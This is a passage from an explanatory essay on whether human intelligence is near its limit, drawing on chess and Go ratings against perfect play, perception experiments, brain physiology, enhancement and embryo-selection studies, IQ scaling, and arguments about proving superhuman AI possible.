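rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

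The error is measured in pawns, with a given loss counting for less when one side is far ahead. The average error was 0.0883 for players rated 2200 and 0.0572 for players rated 2700, so the error that remained at 2700 was almost twice as large as the improvement from 2200. A player who made no errors would be rated 3571.

Regan also gave an argument that doesn't depend on the line. If a player rated 2800 could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, they would score 1% of the points. Under the Elo formula, that means a gap of about 800 points, so the perfect player's rating would be at most about 3600. But nobody can check whether the 2800 player would get that draw, and the best programs have since reached ratings above 3600.

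Notes from Regan's later seminar, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), start from chess programs instead. They define a player as "top-class" if it would score at least 25% against every possible opponent. A 25% score corresponds to a rating about 190 points below the opponent's. Regan finds it plausible that the best programs are top-class when they have enough time and vary their moves a little. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player could have a rating above the 3800s. He treats 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. If that is right, Carlsen at his peak would have drawn between one game in 18 and about one in 300 against a perfect player, and lost the rest.

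The game data can't confirm this range. One fitted line put error-free play at a rating of only 3193, and another, based on how often players chose the move the program ranked first, put it above 5000. Regan warns that his analysis can't reliably measure strength above about 3100. It is also unclear what rating "perfect" play would earn, because a player could avoid every blunder and still choose dull moves that let weaker opponents draw. The evidence does establish that the best human player is at least several hundred points below the best possible performance.

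### What Go players found out in 2016

No one has computed perfect play for the full Go board, so professionals used to guess how far they were from it. They usually gave the number of extra stones they would need at the start for an even game against a perfect player, commonly three or four.

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Lee said AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Professionals had expected to fall short of perfect play, but they seem to have been surprised by how many of their established ideas were wrong.

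Master wasn't near perfection either. A few months later it lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, while no person has been above 3,900. Taken literally, that difference gives AlphaGo Zero odds of about 1,600 to 1 against the best human player. But people lose every time, so the program's rating comes from games against other programs, and we shouldn't rely on the exact figure. An estimate of how far people were from perfect play would have been too low if it was based on Master, and the same may be true of one based on AlphaGo Zero.

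Researchers can also use programs that play better than people to grade human moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) defines the "Human-AI Gap" as the difference in quality between people's decisions and those of a stronger program. It points out that researchers couldn't use a program no better than people to detect improvements in human play.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the Go program KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, comparing the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's choice. The quality of human play barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% were not necessarily mistakes, because several moves can be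 equally good. In Regan's analysis, even major chess programs agree on the best move only about 75% of the time.

Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement among moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and also after move 20, when nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. This suggests that players did not improve just by memorizing the program's moves. A natural experiment suggests that access to the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean army, who couldn't use the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

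By 2015, the quality of professionals' moves had levelled off, after generations of full-time training with clear feedback on every game. Yet they were still able to improve within a few years once they had better examples to learn from. A long plateau in human performance is therefore poor evidence that people have reached even their own limit, let alone the limit for all possible minds.

People have not caught up with the programs since. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. To measure how much the outcome in one part of the board depended on other parts, they added stones at random and recorded which areas changed together in KataGo's prediction of who would control them. Professionals now play positions whose parts depend more on each other than they did before AlphaGo, although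 the trend began around 2008. In balanced positions, professionals' error rate still rises through the late middle of the game, as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low.

### Combining sight and touch

People do much better at some tasks in perception, where psychologists compare them with an ideal observer, a hypothetical judge who makes the best possible use of noisy evidence. Suppose you look at a block while holding it. Sight and touch each give you an estimate of its size, and both are slightly off. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate is an average that gives each sense a weight proportional to 1 divided by the variance of its errors. If V is the variance for sight and H the variance for touch, the combined estimate has a variance of

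V × H / (V + H)

*Optimal integration of intraneural somatosensory feedback with visual information* notes that this is the lowest possible variance, given the noise in each sense. For example, suppose the typical error is 4 mm for touch, 3 mm for sight when the view is clear, and 8 mm for sight when it is blurred.

| Method | Typical error, clear view | Typical error, blurred view |
|---|---|---|
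| Rely on the better sense | 3.0 mm | 4.0 mm |
| Take a simple average | 2.5 mm | 4.5 mm |
| Use the best weights | 2.4 mm | 3.6 mm |

With a clear view, a simple average is almost as good as the best method, so near-optimal accuracy there would be weak evidence that people use the best method. The blurred view is a better test, because people have to rely more on touch to do well.

In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, Ernst and Banks (2002) had people judge an object's size by sight and touch together while adding noise to what they saw. As sight became less reliable, people relied more on touch, much as the formula predicts. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* found that people also adjust how much they rely on each sense when a tool changes how sensitive their touch is.

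People can also combine clues near-optimally within a single sense. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, asked people to judge the size of a disk held between thumb and index finger. The distance between the fingers gives one clue, and the way the curved edge dents the skin gives another. People combined the two optimally instead of relying on the better clue alone or taking a simple average.

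People don't always combine their senses optimally. In *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*, Kirsch and Kunde (2019) had people move cursors by hand around objects they could see. The influence of each sense changed in the right direction, but the amounts differed systematically from the optimal ones.

"Optimal" here also means only the best possible given the noise in each sense. People could make perfect use of the information from their eyes and fingers and still do far worse than someone with a ruler.

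### Finding a short route

People are also good at small travelling salesman problems, at least when they can see the points. In *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, MacGregor and Ormerod (1996) asked people to draw the shortest round trip through 10 or 20 points on a page. With 10 points there are 181,440 possible routes, and with 20 there are about 60 million billion. The best human routes were on average within 0.75% of the shortest. Other volunteers later tried the same problems, and their routes were on average 2.7% too long with 10 points and 8.2% with 20.

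People can't be searching through all those routes. *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* used problems of 10 to 120 points and found that solution times grew roughly in line with the number of points, while the number of possible routes grows far faster. Seeing the points in a picture makes much of the search unnecessary. The shortest route never crosses itself, and it visits the points on the outer edge in order, so a person can start with the outline and fit in the points inside it. MacGregor and Ormerod argue that a problem's difficulty depends on the number of points inside the outline, not the total.

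Seeing the points in a picture is probably much of the reason people do so well. If you had the same 20 points as a table of 190 distances, you would have all the information needed to find the shortest route but no outline to follow, and you would probably do much worse. A computer program that uses only distances would do as well with the table as with the picture.

Even with the picture, individuals miss improvements that other people see. *Wisdom of the Crowds in Traveling Salesman Problems* describes a method that combines many people's routes into one. Averaged over all the problems, the combined routes were better than those of the best individual. An 8% shortfall would be expensive for a delivery company, though it may not matter to someone running errands.

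### Guessing the next word

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next token in a text. A token is usually a word or part of one. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models at this task. Sixty people read passages from the web one token at a time and guessed what came next, and 29% of their 18,530 guesses were right. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model less than a thousandth its size beat every participant.

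Practice didn't seem to help. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and were right 26% to 32% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because people aren't used to guessing fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

Nobody knows the best possible score, because a writer can often continue a sentence in many ways. But it is at least 56%, the score GPT-3 achieved, which is about twice what people managed. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models may have outscored people partly because they store more general knowledge, and adds that a good predictor may still be a poor planner. Newer models are far more capable than GPT-3, but a stronger predictor could only increase the minimum gap between people and the best possible performance.

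### Where people fall short

We can't put these shortfalls on a single scale. A top chess player may be about 1% from perfect if we count blunders per move in an endgame, but very far from perfect if we count results against a perfect opponent. Both can be accurate because a game has many moves and the opponent can exploit any mistake.

People come close to the best possible result when they can take in the problem at a glance and the answer requires little calculation, as in judging the size of a block or joining ten dots. These tasks rely on eyes, hands and a sense of space that evolution had a very long time to improve. People fall much further short when they have to follow many lines of play, each several steps deep, or draw on more facts than anyone can remember. The same change appears within a single task in the route problems, where the average shortfall triples between 10 points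 and 20.

This pattern fits Towell's suggestion that human minds suit the problems our ancestors faced. It doesn't refute Chollet's claim that people are nearly perfect learners, because AlphaGo needed millions of games against itself and GPT-3 needed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The perception experiments come closest to testing that claim, because they measure how well people use limited evidence. People do well in them, but combining two estimates of a block's size is a far simpler problem than learning physics.

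### Are these tasks typical?

A critic could object that we can calculate the best possible result only for tasks with fixed rules and a clear score. Computers are especially good at such tasks, so a large gap between human performance and the best possible result on them may be only weak evidence of a similar gap in running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

People come close to the best possible result on some other tasks where it can be calculated, such as judging sizes and joining dots, so choosing tasks in this way doesn't always produce a large gap. Chess and Go might even make people look unusually good, because professionals start as children, study the same game all their lives, and find out within hours whether they won. A hospital manager may never learn whether a different decision would have worked better. People still fall well short of perfect play after centuries of practice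 with quick feedback, so it would be surprising if they had come closer to perfection in work without that feedback.

But the best possible performance in these other fields may not be very good, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about forecasting. A hospital manager might have learned little from experience and still be close to the best possible performance.

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) says that its method of grading moves can transfer to other decisions if each option has a well-defined value that people find hard to see. That might work for scheduling aircraft or designing a circuit. For most political and business decisions, nobody can calculate what the alternatives would have been worth, even years later. So the critic is right that we have no such measurements for much of what people care about.

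### Does a gap in a game matter elsewhere?

Another objection is that being much better than people at a game may be of little use for anything else. Chess programs have been stronger than any person for about two decades, but they can still only play chess. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as still a rare example of machines' strategies changing how people solve problems.

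Next-word prediction provides some support for this objection. GPT-2, an earlier and smaller model than GPT-3, was better than people at guessing the next token but worse at writing coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that predicting well requires considering everything that might plausibly come next, while writing requires only one reasonable continuation. So in 2022, a large lead over people in prediction was a poor guide to writing ability. But developers then trained larger models in the same way, added further training, and obtained systems that write well. An advantage that seems useless in one system may therefore contribute to something useful in a later one.

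To judge whether people are near a ceiling, we need to know why they lose to chess programs, more than whether those programs can do anything else. If people lose because they can follow only a few lines of play and have to judge the rest by feel, the same weakness should affect their work on long proofs, large computer programs and complicated plans. It would matter less in tasks like comforting a friend, which don't depend on looking many steps ahead.

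People may also lose because they lack ideas. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* distinguishes knowledge that people and machines share from knowledge that only machines have. Its example of the latter is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee, which astonished Lee and the commentators. People can learn some of these ideas. After seeing only a few examples, chess grandmasters applied concepts that researchers had extracted from a program. Their brains were no faster afterwards, so speed and memory alone would not explain that part of the gap.

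A child can learn the rules of Go in minutes, yet generations of full-time professionals missed good ideas in the game. Medicine and engineering are much larger subjects, so experts there may well have missed more, but no program can yet grade decisions across those fields as KataGo grades moves in Go.

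## What brains, evolution and enhancement studies show

Comparing people with perfect players shows how far people fall short, but not whether a human brain could do better. Making brains much more intelligent would show that today's best minds have not reached a limit, but a proof that brains can't get much better would apply only to systems made of neurons.

### Longer wires and noisier ones

*The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article by the science writer Douglas Fox, explains why enlarging a brain brings less and less benefit. Larger brains need longer axons, the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to another, so signals take longer to arrive. Wider axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width increases the speed by only about 40% and doubles the energy it uses.

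By that rule, an axon must be four times as wide to carry signals twice as fast. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, its volume would grow eightfold. To keep delays the same, an axon crossing it would have to be twice as long and four times as wide, so the axon would take up 32 times as much space (2 × 4 × 4). A fatty coating on many axons eases the problem, but wiring still takes up a growing share of the brain as brains get larger. Large brains also limit their wiring by dividing into specialized areas with few long connections between them. Cows don't seem any cleverer than mice, although a cow's brain is more than 100 times as large.

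Smaller neurons would keep the wires between them (axons) short, but very thin axons are unreliable. Neurons produce signals by opening ion channels, tiny valves that let charged particles in and out of the cell. Heat sometimes opens a valve by accident. In a wide axon this makes no difference, because a signal needs many valves opening together. An axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) has so few valves that one accidental opening can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin, a Cambridge neuroscientist who worked on this calculation, thinks the axons in the brain's grey matter are "pretty close to the physical limit". The thinnest probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second.

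Human-like brains could have somewhat more processing power than ours, by an estimate from the neuroscientist Michel Hofman. He puts the peak at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times today's average, and expects brains larger than that to be less efficient.

These limits apply to neurons that run on the energy a body can supply. Laughlin doubts that they amount to a hard limit like the speed of light and expects diminishing returns instead. The limits also depend on the design of the neurons. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do, but in primates they hardly grow, so many more fit into the same space. According to Scientific American, the human brain holds 100 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms (later counts are closer to 86 billion), while a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to hold 100 billion. A biologist who had studied only rodents might therefore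 have concluded that no animal our size could have a brain like ours.

The article also gives a reason to think that the basic design can't be improved much. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, it is often a good one. But it may be good only for animals that build everything from cells. Octopuses and people independently evolved similar eyes, yet a telescope can detect more distant objects than either kind of eye. Similarly, a machine made of other materials would not have the problem of ion channels opening by accident.

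### If it were easy, evolution would have done it

Limits on size and wiring don't rule out smaller improvements, such as a better memory, but evolution gives a general reason to doubt those too. If a simple change made people more intelligent with no drawbacks, some of our ancestors would probably have had it by chance and left more children, and nearly everyone would have it by now. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) call this the evolutionary optimality challenge in *The Wisdom of Nature*. They think anyone who proposes an enhancement should be able to explain why evolution hasn't already produced it, and they describe three kinds of explanation.

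Conditions have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain uses about a fifth of the energy that a resting body needs, which was hard to supply when food was scarce. Doubling the brain's supply would take about 20 more watts, or roughly 400 kilocalories a day, and most people in rich countries could easily eat that much more. Babies' heads also had to fit through the birth canal, but caesarean sections have relaxed that limit. Reading and arithmetic, which hunter-gatherers had no use for, are now very useful.

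Another is that evolution selects for having descendants, and we may want something different. A mutation that made people brilliant mathematicians but slightly less likely to have children would tend to disappear, however much we valued it.

Lastly, evolution can't produce everything that would be useful. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives silicon chips inside the brain as an example. Evolution also has no foresight, so it can get stuck when every small change is harmful, even if a large one would help. The appendix may be an example, because losing it might be an advantage but a smaller one gets infected more easily. Evolution is slow, too. A mutation that increases the number of descendants by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of the population to half of it, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation.

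The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig were less hopeful about enhancement in 2011. They argued that many mental abilities have a best level, and that going beyond it makes people worse at what they are trying to do. Concentration is one of these. Suppose that someone who spends t seconds on a task gets a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its value, so that most of the value comes early, and then takes five seconds to switch to the next task. Their average gain per second is

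(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

This is highest, at 0.104, if they switch after about three seconds. If they stay for ten seconds, it falls by about a third, to 0.067. A drug that made people concentrate for longer would therefore help those who switch too soon and harm those who already switch at the right time.

Improving one ability can also damage another. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, who had an apparently unlimited memory but was bad at remembering faces. Shereshevskii noticed every change of expression, so the same person looked different to him each time.

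Trade-offs like these make it unlikely that a single pill or gene could make anyone superintelligent, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence in general. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on nearly all the others, including puzzles. We wouldn't expect that if getting better at one kind of thinking usually meant getting worse at another. Hills and Hertwig also say their argument doesn't mean that the human mind is optimally designed or can't be improved.

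### Schooling, training and drugs

Education is the most reliable way anyone has found to raise scores on IQ tests, on which the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. In 2018, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education adds about 1 to 5 points. The answer depended on the method:

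- Studies that took account of people's earlier test scores found about 1 point per year.
- Studies of reforms that kept children in school for longer found about 2.
- Studies of children born just before or just after the cut-off date for starting school found about 5.

Average IQ scores also rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Genes can't change that fast, so the causes must be environmental, such as better schools and nutrition. By this trend, an average person from a century ago would score about 70 today, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. James Flynn, who made the trend famous, thought it absurd to conclude that the average person was once intellectually disabled. He suggested that modern life had taught people the kind of abstract classification that the tests reward.

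In some countries the trend has reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg reported in 2018 that the scores of Norwegian conscripts rose until the generation born in the mid-1970s and then fell. Both the rise and the fall appeared among brothers, so they can't have come just from some families having more children than others.

Brain training has done worse than school. In 2010, Adrian Owen and colleagues published an experiment in which more than 11,000 people practised mental exercises online for six weeks. They got better at every exercise but not at other tests, even ones that used closely related skills.

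Stimulants have small effects on healthy adults. Roberts and colleagues combined the existing experiments in 2020 and found an average improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations for methylphenidate (Ritalin), about 0.1 for modafinil, and no clear effect for amphetamine. On an IQ scale, 0.2 standard deviations would be 3 points, although most of the experiments tested narrower abilities such as attention and recall. In some experiments, as Hills and Hertwig would predict, the drugs helped low scorers but either had no effect on high scorers or made them perform worse. In a 2023 study by Bowman and colleagues, people tried to choose the most valuable set of objects that would fit in a knapsack. On the drugs, they put in more effort, but the quality of that effort fell.

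None of these methods has raised anyone's intelligence above that of the smartest existing people. We would expect this even if much better brains were possible, because a few weeks of exercises or a dose of Ritalin doesn't change the brain's basic structure.

### The best of ten embryos

Selecting genes can affect how the brain develops in the first place. In fertility treatment, doctors often have several embryos to choose from, and parents could pick the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated that choosing the best of ten would add about 11.5 IQ points on average if the prediction were ideal. We can reproduce the figure like this:

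1. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance is 15², or 225.
2. Suppose that genes with effects that simply add up account for half of this, or 112.5.
3. About half of that genetic variance is between families. The other half, 56.25, is among children of the same parents, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes.
4. The standard deviation among embryos is therefore √56.25, or 7.5 points.
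5. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5.

Real predictions use a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of a great many genetic variants. If a score explains a share R² of the variation in IQ, the same steps give an average gain of

1.54 × 15 × √(R² / 2)

| Share of variation explained | Average gain from the best of ten |
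|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 points |
| 16.4% | 6.6 points |
| 33% | 9.4 points |
| 50% | 11.5 points |

Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, estimated that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would gain about 2.5 IQ points. They found that more accurate genetic scores would increase the gain faster than more embryos would. Even with ideal prediction, choosing from 100 embryos instead of ten would raise the gain only from 11.5 points to about 19. The result for any one child is also very uncertain. In large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height is usually not the tallest.

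Scores have improved since then. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes one that explains 16.4% of the variation on a reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The formula converts that to a gain of 6.6 points. But scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* gives several reasons, including that parents provide their children's home environment as well as their genes. The new score is about an eighth weaker between siblings, which reduces the gain to about 5.8 points.

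*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which criticizes the practice, arrives at a similar figure of 6 points. It adds that when someone takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the two scores differ by 8 points on average. An earlier analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit at 9 points, because it estimated that common genetic variants explain about a third of the variation in test scores. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026), a study of breast cancer scores, advises against routinely choosing embryos by polygenic screening alone, partly because nobody has established the long-term effects on children's health.

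A gain of six IQ points would make little difference to most individuals, but if a whole generation gained that much, about three and a half times as many people would score above 145.

### Selecting again and again

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They thought that combining it with growing eggs and sperm from stem cells could make very large changes possible. A laboratory could take cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs or sperm, combine these with others to make new embryos, and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Nobody has done this with human embryos.

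A simple model shows how much genetic variation might be available. Suppose that intelligence depends equally on 1,000 places in the genome, each with a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each place, so the average person has 1,000 helpful copies out of a possible 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 22. The top person in a billion would have about 1,134, only 57% of the total.

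Real genes interact, and a brain with all 2,000 helpful copies would still need energy and workable axons, so the gains would shrink at some point. But breeders have pushed animal traits far beyond their original range. In a study published in 2014, Zuidhof and colleagues compared strains of chicken raised on the same feed. At eight weeks, birds from a strain that breeders had stopped selecting in 1957 weighed 0.9 kilograms, and birds from a 2005 commercial strain weighed 4.2 kilograms. Fast-growing chickens are also prone to leg and heart problems, the kind of side effect Hills and Hertwig warn about. Weight may be easier to increase than intelligence, but the heaviest chicken alive in 1957 would have been a poor guide to how heavy selection could make chickens.

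### Differences between people

People's intellectual performance already varies widely, although their brains have almost the same design. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives some examples. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of contestants scored zero and someone scored 100. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to about 2800 for a world champion, which implies odds of 100,000 to one in the champion's favour.

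Some of the gap between an average person and Einstein comes from practice and interest, but the gap suggests that an average brain performs well below what a brain of the same size and energy supply can do. Even if a small difference in the brain separates the two, it doesn't follow that another small difference could take someone just as far beyond Einstein.

Differences in intelligence between people don't show that better brains are possible, as AI Impacts explains. Every generation has new mutations, and selection removes the harmful ones only gradually, so we should expect people to differ in intelligence whether or not better brains are possible. The most intelligent people may just be the ones with the fewest harmful mutations. Similarly, you can make most machines worse by breaking a random part, but that doesn't mean you could improve them by adding one.

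Knowing why some people are more intelligent than others would help show how far intelligence can be improved. If the reason is mostly that they have fewer harmful mutations, improvement would stop when no such mutations were left, though that limit might be well above the intelligence of anyone alive, since everyone has some. If the reason is that they have more neurons or better connections, adding neurons or improving connections further might keep helping until the brain needed too much energy and space.

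Brain size accounts for only about 16% of the variation in cognitive ability, based on the correlation of about 0.4 that Bostrom and colleagues give. The brain's connections may matter too. Scientific American describes a 2009 study in which people with shorter paths between brain areas had higher IQs, and another, of only 29 people, in which those with the most direct connections had the best working memory. Both findings fit the idea that wiring limits intelligence, but neither shows how much further the wiring could be improved.

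### From chimpanzees to humans

Another argument is that the range of possible intelligence must be wide, because people can build computers and send things into space while animals can't, and that it would be surprising if humans were at the top of that range. *How Smart Are Humans?* presents this argument and then questions its conclusion.

Human brains have grown to about three times the size of chimpanzee brains since the two lineages separated six or seven million years ago, and both are made of the same kind of cells. The physical change is modest compared with the large difference in what the two species can do. This counts against the idea that any improvement to a brain must bring only a small gain in ability.

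However, much of the difference comes from culture, and no individual could build a rocket without it. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from other people's demonstrations. A fairly small advantage in learning from others may have let knowledge build up over thousands of generations. If so, comparing the space programme with what a chimpanzee can do exaggerates the difference between individual brains, because the programme depended on the combined work of millions of people.

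It also means the step from ape to human may be hard to repeat. People went from almost no accumulated knowledge to a lot of it, but a slightly better brain would start with the knowledge we already have. A larger step might require a new way to share knowledge, such as the direct sharing between digital copies that Genewein and colleagues describe.

### Where IQ runs out

IQ cannot express how far a much more intelligent system would be above people, because an IQ score is a rank within a population. Test designers give the test to a large sample of people, rank the results, and convert each person's rank into a point on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

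| IQ | Share of people who score higher |
|---|---|
| 115 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 190 | 1 in a billion |

With a little over 8 billion people alive, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195. A system would take that rank whether it was slightly or vastly better than every human. Similarly, if a motorcycle entered a marathon, the finishing order would show that it came first but not that it took a quarter of the fastest runner's time. In practice the scale ends well below 195, because test designers use samples of a few thousand people, too few to show what a one-in-a-million performance looks like.

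IQ test designers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 by convention, so an IQ of 150 doesn't mean 50% more intelligence than an IQ of 100.

A few short IQ tests can predict how well a person will do at many other things because people who are good at one kind of problem are usually good at others. This may not be true of machines, so a machine that answers every question on an IQ test correctly might still be unable to run a small shop.

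In the simple genetic model, someone with all 2,000 helpful copies would have a genetic score about 45 standard deviations above the average, which converts to an IQ of about 570. Nobody has ever scored anywhere near that, so we can't tell from an IQ that high which problems such a person could solve.

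## Why building the system looks like the only decisive test

Nobody has observed a mind much more intelligent than the smartest humans, so we may not know whether one is possible until someone builds one.

A single example would prove the claim that some possible system far exceeds humans, but no number of failed attempts could refute it, because the next attempt might succeed. Refuting it would require an impossibility result that covers every design, including those nobody has thought of.

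The philosopher Karl Popper drew attention to this asymmetry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none anywhere else. Popper thought that a claim is scientific only if observations could prove it false. By that standard, "no machine can far exceed people" is a scientific claim and "some machine could" is not, but this doesn't make either more likely to be true.

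The asymmetry also weakens when a claim specifies the system and its resources. You can search a particular field and find that it has no unicorns. Similarly, if a company predicts that a particular design, trained on a particular budget, will outperform the best mathematicians, building that system can show that the prediction is wrong.

Genewein and colleagues think that, for many problems, the only way to find out how good an approximate method can be, and how much computing it needs, may be to find it and run it. They give the example of compressing a file. Any description shorter than the shortest exact one has to leave something out, and no general procedure can tell in advance how much. They expect general intelligence to be unpredictable in the same way, because predicting data is closely related to compressing it. But engineers can still make good guesses about how much a compressed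 photograph will lose, even without a procedure that works for every file, and Genewein and colleagues themselves think that measurements of existing systems can help.

### What failures can tell us

Failures can't refute the possibility, but they can make it much less likely. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a system far more intelligent than people is possible, and that, if it is, each serious attempt to build one has a 10% chance of success. Ten independent attempts then fail. If such a system is possible, the chance of ten failures was 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it is impossible, failure was certain. Your new estimate should be

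(0.8 × 0.35) / (0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 58%

After thirty failed attempts to build a more intelligent system, the probability that one is possible should be about 14%, and after a hundred, about 0.01%. It never reaches zero, but most people would have stopped trying by then.

These figures depend on how good the attempts were and whether they were independent. If each had only a 1% chance of success, failures are much weaker evidence. If they all used the same method, and that method has a 10% chance of being able to work at all, a hundred failures may be no more informative than one.

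| Failed attempts | 10% chance each, independent | 1% chance each, independent | Same method every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| 30 | 14% | 75% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 59% | 78% |

Many past failures in AI should hardly count as evidence that intelligence can't be substantially improved. In 1965, when Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines, the fastest computer performed about three million operations a second. Carlsmith's middle estimate of the speed needed to match a human brain is about 300 million times higher. Today's leading developers have far better computers, but nearly all of them train large neural networks in similar ways. If their systems all levelled off at the same point, that would be closer to one independent failure than to ten.

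We also don't know in advance how likely each attempt is to succeed. Suppose you divide your 80% equally between "possible, with a 10% chance per attempt" and "possible, with a 1% chance per attempt". After thirty independent failures, you should still think there is a 61% chance that such a system is possible, with nearly all of that probability on the 1% version. A reasonable person would first conclude that the task was harder than expected, and only much later that it was impossible.

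### What nobody can prove in advance

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg showed that we can't prove from a very general system's design how intelligent it will be. His predictors are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s, generated by another program, and guess each digit before seeing it. A predictor has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so his results don't depend on computer speed.

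No predictor can learn every sequence. To defeat one, run it and always write down the opposite of its guess. If the predictor guesses 0 at first and afterwards always expects the last digit to repeat, this produces 101010…, and every guess is wrong. The program that writes the sequence contains only a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. It follows that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must have a complexity of roughly n bits itself. (Complexity here again means the length of the shortest program that produces something.)

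Legg also proves that predictors of about this size exist. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random digits and then continues with zeros forever. A predictor needs to be complex only if it has to learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity.

This rules out a short program that can learn everything, but it isn't much of an obstacle to large systems. A neural network with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for up to 16 trillion bits of complexity.

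Legg then shows that a powerful enough predictor can exist without anyone being able to prove that it is powerful:

1. Fix a set of axioms and a large number n. Suppose that these axioms allow a proof that some predictor can learn every sequence up to n bits.
2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that establishes this for some predictor, and prints that predictor.
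3. The program is short, because it contains only the axioms, the rules for checking proofs, and the number n. Even a million takes only 20 bits to write.
4. But the predictor it prints must have a complexity of roughly n bits. When n is large enough, a program this short can't print anything that complex, so there can be no such proof.

This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Legg estimates that, for reasonable axioms, proofs become impossible at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

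So nobody can certify in advance that a system can learn everything up to a high level of complexity. But people can prove narrower claims, for example that a table of chess endgames contains no mistakes. They can also collect evidence about what a system can learn. We judge people's abilities this way, though nobody has proved that any human can learn every sequence up to 1,000 bits.

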